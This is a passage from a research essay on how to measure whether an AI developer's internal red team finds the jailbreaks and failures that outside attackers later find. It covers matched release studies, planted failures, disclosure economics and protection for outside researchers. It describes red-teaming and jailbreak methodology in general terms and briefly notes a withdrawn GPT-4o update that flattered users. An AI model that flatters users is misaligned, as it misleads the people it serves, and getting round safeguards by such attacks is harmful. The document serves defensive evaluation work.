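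A manager can still infer from a low estimate, based on the team's own attacks, that more work of the same kind will find little. But the developer has to observe users to learn about them. OpenAI's production evaluations come closer to observing users than red teaming does because they start from real conversations.

The record must also include repeated encounters with the same failure. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using public bug archives, where most bugs appear once no matter how many people encountered them. If every failure in a list appears once, the formula gives a 100% chance that the next one will be new. Internal red teams may produce similar lists, because a tester usually moves on after finding a failure.

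Some attacks reveal many failures at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes how a single input can open up a large new section of code and add hundreds of items seen only once, which makes the ordinary formula's estimate far too high. Counting the inputs that revealed such items, instead of the items themselves, cut the typical error to a fifth in tests on real programs. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak that unlocks answers to 100 forbidden questions should probably count as one observation.

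In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021), a fuzzer's chance of reaching a particular error rises over time because it uses earlier results to choose its next inputs. People who adjust a jailbreak after each refusal probably improve in much the same way, so an early estimate of their chance of success may be too low.

Finally, the record contains only failures that a person or an automated check recognised. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) makes this point about programs that check for software errors, and it applies equally to a judge model that misclassifies harmful answers as refusals.

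### A matched release study

The most direct way to measure recall is to compare the internal team's findings, one by one, with the failures that outsiders find after release.

The developer first has to freeze its internal list on the day of release. Each entry should record the technique, the suspected weakness, the harm, the date of discovery and any repair. The developer can give an outside body a digital fingerprint of the list, which would reveal later changes without disclosing the contents. It also needs to keep working copies of the whole system, including the classifiers, system prompt and tools, both as released and as it was before the repairs.

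The developer should also write down, at the same time, what counts as a failure. Anthropic did not publish its list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block until after the dispute over Amazon's report. If there had been a study of that release, both sides could have argued about whether to include the case.

For a fixed period, perhaps six months, the researchers then collect failures from bounty reports, public posts, user complaints and the developer's monitoring of misuse. They count a failure only after confirming it, and they merge duplicate reports. They should also keep the sources separate, because a team might anticipate most of the failures that hobbyists find but few of those that criminals find.

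Next, at least two coders compare each outside failure with the internal list. They need to know in advance whether they are matching techniques or underlying weaknesses, and the study should report both if possible. The coders should work from descriptions without names, dates or repair records, so that they can't tell which matches would make the developer look good. Some pairs should come from the same list, which makes the origin of each description harder to guess.

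Even careful coders make mistakes. If they miss 20% of the true matches and wrongly match 5% of the other failures, a true recall of 30% will appear as 27.5%, and one of 80% as 65%. Having two people code every pair shows how often they disagree, and a few pairs with known answers can help correct the result.

Matching errors can also distort capture-recapture estimates without any visible sign. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) compared exact matching with matching by effect and found that the share of 95% intervals containing the true total fell from about 95% to 89% in one setting and 40% in another.

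The last step is to replay every outside failure on the stored release, to exclude any that entered the product after testing. Each failure needs more than one replay, because an attack that succeeds 5% of the time will usually fail on a single try but has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50. For long conversations, a tester may have to adapt the later messages to the model's new replies.

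### Counting the failures that repairs prevented

Because repairs hide overlap, a study that counts only successful attacks after release will miss the team's best work.

Suppose outsiders find 40 failures that existed at release, and 12 of them match the internal list, so the visible overlap is 30%. The developer also has records of attacks that its safeguards blocked. Researchers replay these attacks on the copy from before the repairs and find another 20 failures that outsiders would have reached. The coders match all 20 to the internal list. The internal team therefore found 32 of the 60 failures, a recall of 53%.

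The matching step is necessary here too, because retraining a model can remove weaknesses nobody had noticed, and the team should not get credit for finding those. The result will still be approximate. An attacker blocked by a repair may go on to find another weakness, when otherwise they might have stopped after their first success.

A cleaner test would give outsiders the unrepaired version in a closed setting before release. It would show which failures they find before any are fixed, but it would leave out criminals and ordinary users. The two studies would complement each other, and a large difference between their results would be evidence of how well hired testers represent everyone else.

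### How much 40 failures can show

If the 40 failures in the example are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the visible overlap of 30% is about 18% to 45%. This would rule out an overlap of 60%, but would not distinguish a team that anticipates 20% of the surviving failures from one that anticipates 40%. With 120 matches among 400 failures, the interval would narrow to about 26% to 35%.

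The 40 failures are unlikely to be a random sample. One skilled hacker might supply 15 of them, all using variations of the same idea. If the sample contained only as much information as 20 independent failures, the interval would widen to about 15% to 52%. Researchers can allow for this by recalculating the result many times with different random selections of reporters rather than failures, but no such calculation can correct for attacks that nobody noticed.

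An average can also hide large differences between kinds of failure. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, checked how many of the scanner's findings AI reviewers also found. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the SQL injection flaws on the scanner's list, which let attackers send commands to a database, but none of the request forgery flaws, which let attackers trick a user's browser into acting for them. The list is not a complete record of real flaws, so this measures agreement between two tools. Still, the company could not have seen from a single average which kind of flaw needed another method.

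### Weighting by harm and allowing for effort

A simple count gives a rude joke the same importance as a universal jailbreak for weapons advice. Suppose two of the 40 failures are serious enough that each counts 20 times as much as any of the others, which makes the total weight 78. The 12 matches give a harm-weighted overlap of 64% if they include both serious failures, 40% if they include one and 15% if they include neither.

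Researchers could also weight each failure by the number of people who encountered it, which suits failures in ordinary use better than rare attacks. Because the result depends heavily on the weights, researchers should choose them before they see the matches. Publishing the unweighted count as well lets readers judge how much difference the weights make.

The measured overlap also depends on how much effort each side put in. Outsiders who spend 100,000 hours on a model will find failures that an internal team could not have found in 1,000, even if both search in the same way. The study therefore needs to record the hours people worked and the number of attempts or amount of computing that programs used. Researchers can then repeatedly draw smaller samples from the larger search and calculate the overlap at equal effort.

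They also need a standard of comparison, since two equally skilled teams with the same habits won't find exactly the same failures. They can get one by dividing the internal team into two groups that work separately on the same version. In the 100-failure system, two groups with the same easy set would share 65% of their finds, while outsiders with a separate set would share only 16% with either group. That gap would show that the outsiders searched differently. If the two internal groups also shared only 16%, the low overlap with outsiders could come mainly from luck and too little searching.

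### Planted failures

An organiser can also plant known failures in a system and count how many the team finds. Harlan Mills proposed this for software in 1972. If testers find 30 real faults and 15 of 20 planted ones, they have presumably found three quarters of the real faults too, which puts the number of real faults at 40.

The calculation works only if planted and real faults are equally hard to find. Briand and colleagues cite an objection from 1984 that planted faults are much easier to find because real ones are hard to imitate. If so, the calculation will overstate the team's recall.

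The NASA experiments reduced this problem by using documents in which the organisers had put back real defects. An AI developer could similarly give an old release to a new team and check how many of the failures later found by outsiders the team also finds. The testers must not already know about those failures, which is hard to ensure when hackers have published them. If language models are used as attackers, their training data may include descriptions of the failures.

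The number of planted failures can also affect the result. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws in C programs with one flaw per file, but only 46% when there were nine. The models tended to report a few flaws and stop. A test with one planted failure could therefore overstate the share of failures an automated red team would find when there are many.

Planted failures are most useful for testing whether a team can recognise a particular weakness. They reveal little about which weaknesses outsiders would choose to exploit, because the organiser decides what to plant.

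### What developers would have to release

For a matched study, outside researchers would need the dated internal list, the reports received after release, a record of the effort spent on each search and the repair history. They would also need to run attacks on the stored versions. Publishing all this would help attackers, but a government institute or another trusted body could do the matching in private. It could publish the counts for each kind of failure, how often the coders disagreed and the rules for including a case.

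Better reporting channels would make the outside list more complete. *FLARE-AI* (2026) finds that many vendors have no clearly defined reporting channel and that others accept only narrow categories of security flaws. Many bounties exclude bias and misinformation. A study based on bounty reports could therefore find high recall for jailbreaks while leaving out entire kinds of failure that users encounter.

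The published comparisons closest to this design each lack an essential part. Atefi and colleagues compared kinds of browser flaws rather than individual flaws. OpenAI forecast how often known kinds of failure would occur, but not which new failures outsiders would find. Developers may have made fuller comparisons privately. OpenAI's study shows that a developer can record its predictions before a release and later publish how far off they were, and the same practice would work for a list of jailbreaks.

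## What low overlap implies

If outsiders would rarely have discovered the failures an internal team found, the developer may have spent resources fixing problems that would never have hurt anyone. Eric Rescorla made a similar argument about software in 2004. He added that a published fix can do harm because it shows attackers where to look.

### The case against finding flaws

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* compares two ways a flaw can come to light. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds it and the software's maker publishes a fix. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. The cost of these attacks is *C*<sub>pub</sub>. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw and uses it secretly until someone notices. This secret use adds a further cost, *C*<sub>priv</sub>.

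A researcher who keeps quiet avoids both costs unless someone else finds the flaw. Let *p<sub>r</sub>* be the chance of that, and assume that the second finder is always an attacker. Publishing then reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

*p<sub>r</sub>* has to exceed 80% if secret attacks would add a quarter to the total cost, and 50% if they would double it.

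Rescorla estimated *p<sub>r</sub>* from how quickly flaws run out, assuming that researchers find them in random order. In a small pool, each discovery leaves noticeably fewer flaws, so the rate of discovery falls. If the rate stays constant, the pool must be so large that two people will hardly ever find the same flaw. Data from a US government index of flaws showed little sign that the rate was falling. None of the four programs Rescorla examined separately, including Windows NT 4.0, had a significant trend.

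On the assumptions most favourable to publishing, half of the unpublished flaws would still be found within about 2.5 years, and all of them eventually. But keeping a flaw secret postpones the harm, and economists give less weight to later harm. With a discount of 3% a year, publishing is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more harm than publication. Rescorla doubted that the difference was even 10%, because secret attacks soon reveal a flaw and many owners are slow to install fixes.

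### How the argument has held up

Measured rediscovery rates show that *p<sub>r</sub>* is not negligible, but they don't settle whether publishing is worthwhile. The rates of roughly 8% to 13% in the studies by Ozment and by Herr and colleagues count only second reports that arrived before the fix, and a flaw that nobody reports can stay open for years. If secret flaws last 6.9 years on average, as RAND estimated, each has about a 52% chance of becoming public within five years. That is just enough to justify publishing if secret attacks would double the cost, but not if they would increase it by only a quarter.

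Later studies disagree about whether flaws run out. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter) found strong statistical evidence that reported flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system, declined over 7.5 years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the study to 22 years and found that both OpenBSD and Firefox became less vulnerable. But *M-STAR* (2018) reports a stable rate of reported flaws in Debian, a version of Linux, with signs of an increase. The number of people looking for flaws grew over this period, which could have kept the rate up even if fewer flaws remained.

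The assumption that people find flaws in random order is easier to challenge, because Atefi and colleagues conclude that people usually find and fix easy flaws during development. In Firefox, a second person found 12.37% of the flaws in development releases and 9.27% of those in stable releases, even though fewer outsiders reported flaws in development releases (285, compared with 413). Flaws in development releases also stayed open longer, which may explain part of the gap. If people do fix the easy flaws first, those fixes partly cause the low rediscovery after release, so low rediscovery is poor evidence that the fixes were useless.

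Rescorla's conclusion also depends on makers having to announce each fix. He acknowledges in a footnote that finding flaws might be worthwhile if makers could fix them without disclosing them. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can often do this, because it can update a safety classifier for every user at once. *C*<sub>pub</sub> is then close to zero, and even a small chance of rediscovery justifies an inexpensive repair. This reasoning doesn't apply to models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot update the copies.

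### What a fix is worth

For an AI developer, the expected benefit of finding and fixing a failure is roughly

$$B = pH - c$$

where *p* is the chance that an attacker would reach the failure while the system is in use, *H* is the harm that the fix would then prevent, and *c* is the cost of finding and fixing it. That cost should include any harmless requests that the repair blocks.

Suppose a developer finds and fixes 50 failures for $40,000 each, and each failure would cause $200,000 of harm if an attacker exploited it.

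| Chance that an attacker reaches each failure | Failures attackers would have reached | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5 | $1 million | $2 million | −$1 million |
| 60% | 30 | $6 million | $2 million | $4 million |

Fixing the failures breaks even when adversaries have a 20% chance of exploiting each one, which is the cost of a fix divided by the harm. But averages can mislead, because one severe failure can justify the work at a lower chance. If one of the 50 failures would cause $50 million of harm instead of $200,000, the net benefit at a 10% chance is nearly $4 million.

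Once the team has found a failure, it has already paid for the search. If $30,000 of the $40,000 spent per failure goes to finding it, fixing it costs another $10,000 and prevents an expected $20,000 of harm, even at a 10% chance of exploitation. Low overlap may therefore justify changing how the team searches, but it is a poor reason to leave known failures unfixed.

The harm prevented is also much smaller if a repair blocks one jailbreak and leaves similar ones open.

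### Four explanations for a low figure

An internal team's findings may rarely match outsiders' because the system has very many failures, the team searched in the wrong place, it was looking for rarer and worse harms, or its repairs worked. Having two internal groups search separately and giving outsiders the version from before the repairs, both described earlier, can help distinguish these explanations.

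| Explanation | Overlap between two internal groups | Overlap with outsiders on the unrepaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Very large pool | Low | Low |
| Wrong place | High | Low |
| Rarer and worse harms | High | Low overall, higher for severe failures |
| Repairs that worked | High | High |

Low overlap between internal groups can also mean that neither searched for long enough. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten inexpensive language models to find 95 software flaws that their company's AI system had already discovered. Each model searched four times with the same instructions. On average, a single search found only 68% of the flaws that the same model found across its four searches combined. A developer should therefore repeat each search and see whether new failures keep appearing before concluding that the pool of failures is huge.

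Firefox still had many undiscovered flaws after years of searching. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that one Firefox release fixed 271 flaws identified with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Mozilla nevertheless believes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. That forecast may not apply to language models, since CNAS expects some jailbreaks to remain possible in any model.

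If the pool of failures is very large, developers should put more effort into limiting what an attacker can do with any one failure. Firefox runs each website in a separate process, so an attacker often has to combine two flaws to reach beyond that process. An AI developer could similarly restrict which files and accounts an agent can reach.

The search for flaws in Firefox also missed certain places. Mozilla's internal red team relied largely on fuzzing, which works better on some parts of the code than on others. Skilled researchers read the code and found flaws that fuzzers missed, and the AI model could do the same. A second method would probably have helped more than extra hours of fuzzing. Mozilla doesn't say how many of the 271 flaws attackers would have used, so the case shows a gap in coverage, but the red team's recall remains unknown.

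A team that looks for rare and terrible harms, such as an engineered epidemic, rather than common ones, such as fraud, may have low overlap and still be doing its job. The developer should be able to show that it chose those harms before the search began, since anyone can offer this explanation afterwards. It should also check that the team tries simple methods as well as elaborate ones. A separate team can look for the common failures.

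If overlap is low because the repairs worked, the developer should keep the team and its methods. A manager who sees only that outsiders never exploit the team's findings might cut its budget, and outsiders would then exploit failures that the team would have found in time to repair.

These explanations can all be partly true of the same system. A team may anticipate most role-play attacks, miss most cipher attacks and have too little time to test long conversations, so it helps to make the comparisons separately for each kind of attack.

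### When shared tools make overlap high

When many people search with similar AI tools, the chance that someone else will find a known failure can rise quickly. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* policy now requires anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public. The kernel's security team says that several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. People who report these bugs must still withhold the code that triggers them, so that attackers don't get a working method.

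Rescorla's own inequality favors publishing when rediscovery is likely. If the chance of rediscovery is 95% and secret attacks would add a quarter to the harm, the expected harm from keeping a failure secret is about 1.19 times that from publishing it.

Simecek and colleagues provide some evidence of how much such searches overlap. They counted a flaw as found only if the model identified the same code, cause, conditions and impact. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four searches. When the models also received a short briefing on the code, every model found the same 21 flaws, and none found 11 others. Eighteen of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP programs, and nine of the 11 were in C programs.

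The researchers told the models which files to examine, so an attacker who had to search a whole program would probably find fewer of the flaws. The results also come from a company that develops such tools. Still, a developer would be unwise to assume that a flaw is safe because finding it once required an advanced AI system.

For flaws that are easy to find with shared tools, the speed of repair matters most. Suppose there is a 5% chance each day that an attacker finds a known flaw. The chance that an attacker finds it before the developer fixes it is about 14% if the fix takes three days and about 79% if it takes 30.

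High overlap can also be falsely reassuring. If an internal team and outsiders use the same automated attacker, the team may anticipate nearly everything those outsiders find but miss whatever the tool cannot find. Someone using a different method could then find failures that both groups missed.

### Widening the search

*HoF-Bench* supports using varied testers, though the gain was modest. One search by each of the four best models found 68 flaws in expectation, compared with 65 for four searches by the strongest model. Going from one search to four helped more, adding about 12 to 20 flaws per model. Twelve searches split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, about half the $128 cost of the strongest model's four searches.

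Language models may be more alike than people with different training and aims, so adding varied human testers could uncover more new failures than adding more models. The theory of overlapping searches suggests this, but only if the failures that are easy to find differ for the new testers. Hiring people of different nationalities who all use the same published jailbreaks may change little.

The evidence for bounties is better, since outsiders added to internal testing in both Anthropic's public challenge and the browser data. Atefi and colleagues recommend directing rewards towards the kinds of flaw that attackers exploit. They also note that programmes typically don't pay for duplicate reports. This saves money but discourages the reports that would show which failures are easiest to find. Even a small payment for duplicates might be worthwhile.

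### Staged release, monitoring and repair

In a staged release, a developer first gives a system to a limited group, then expands access if nothing goes badly wrong. This can reveal common failures that testers didn't think of, but it will usually miss the rarest ones, as will replaying past conversations.

Staged release also depends on someone recognising the failure, and that recognition did not happen in OpenAI's small trial of the flattering GPT-4o update. A limited release to trusted customers provides little evidence about criminals, who may be excluded or may wait for wider access. The case for staged release therefore rests more on limiting early damage than on any measured ability to predict attacks.

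Monitoring and fast repair reduce the harm in the formula even when the internal team has missed a failure, because they shorten the time attackers have to use it. A failure that causes $10,000 of damage a day costs $30,000 if the developer stops it after three days and $300,000 after thirty. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and Anthropic had a new classifier ready less than three weeks after Amazon's report.

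CNAS recommends matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak. A developer can block one technique, fix its safeguards more broadly, require users to verify their identity, or withdraw the model. If the jailbreak helps with cyberattacks, the government can also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

Monitoring and repair after release are not enough where a single use could cause a catastrophe. An attacker who obtains instructions for a dangerous virus keeps them after the developer repairs the model. Monitoring also misses attackers who hide their purpose well, so it cannot fully replace searching for failures before release.

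### Protecting outside researchers

People who test a model without an invitation risk being sued or losing their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* points out that developers cite internal red teaming as evidence of safety, although outsiders cannot validate the results. Stanford HAI also found that none of the seven leading developers it assessed offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

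Researchers who study ordinary security flaws have more legal protection than those who study how AI models behave. In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. But the policy may not cover someone who investigates, for example, whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. Ilona Cohen, a senior lawyer at the bounty platform HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

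In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a voluntary safe harbor agreement to fill this gap. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against authorised researchers and to support them if someone else does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protecting researchers from account suspensions as well, provided they disclose their findings responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer most of this by contract without waiting for a new law.

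Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. *FLARE-AI* surveys 12 reporting systems, only three of which allow anonymous reports. It finds little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same weakness could affect several models. A researcher who wants to warn five companies may have to complete five different forms, and a company that receives no report may leave the weakness unfixed.

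The proposed solution is a single form with six required questions that can send one report to many developers, databases and security agencies. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, following *In-house evaluation is not enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues. The system doesn't store reports centrally by default, so it is less likely to become a target for hackers, but each additional recipient could leak the report.

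Shared reporting could increase an internal team's recall, since the team could test its own model for failures that outsiders had found in other models. Nobody has yet published data on whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs. If it does increase reporting, a team's measured recall may fall at first, because the list of outside failures will include many that nobody used to report.

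### What a clean result can support

The value of a clean red-team result depends on the team's recall. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system has one serious failure that outsiders would reach. Its red team searches and finds nothing. If the team had a 60% chance of finding such a failure, the probability that one remains falls to about 29%. If the team had only a 10% chance, the probability falls only to about 47%.

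A developer can use its teams' record on earlier releases to estimate that chance. The estimate will be rough, particularly if the new model has different abilities or the attackers have new tools. Each type of harm needs its own estimate, because a team that anticipates most cyber jailbreaks may be poor at finding failures in long personal conversations.

A clean red-team result can reasonably support release when the search was strong, the remaining risk is acceptable and the developer can detect and repair what the team missed. It applies only to the version the team attacked, with the same classifiers and tools. It cannot justify removing monitoring, and it only weakly supports release when one missed failure could be catastrophic.

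### Other reasons to attack a model

Internal red teaming has purposes that overlap doesn't measure. One is to find out what a model can do. If testers get it to write a working cyberattack, the developer learns that the model needs strong safeguards, even if no outsider would have used the same prompt.

Another purpose of red teaming is to produce training data and other material for improving safeguards, as OpenAI's automated red teaming has done. An attack that no outsider would ever try can still help if training on it teaches the model to resist attacks that outsiders do try. A developer could test this by training one version of a classifier with the red team's findings and another without them, then comparing them on outsiders' attacks that neither has seen. If 30% of those attacks get past the version trained without the findings and 12% get past the version trained with them, the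 findings were useful, even if the red team and the outsiders had no technique in common.

Rescorla allows for similar benefits in software. His argument is mainly about routinely publishing new examples of known kinds of flaw. He thinks it may well be worthwhile to research new kinds of flaw, automatic ways of finding flaws, and better defences.

These purposes can justify a red team's budget even when the team and outsiders find mostly different failures. But to cite the team's results as evidence that outsiders won't break the system, a developer needs to know how often the team had already found the failures that outsiders discovered.
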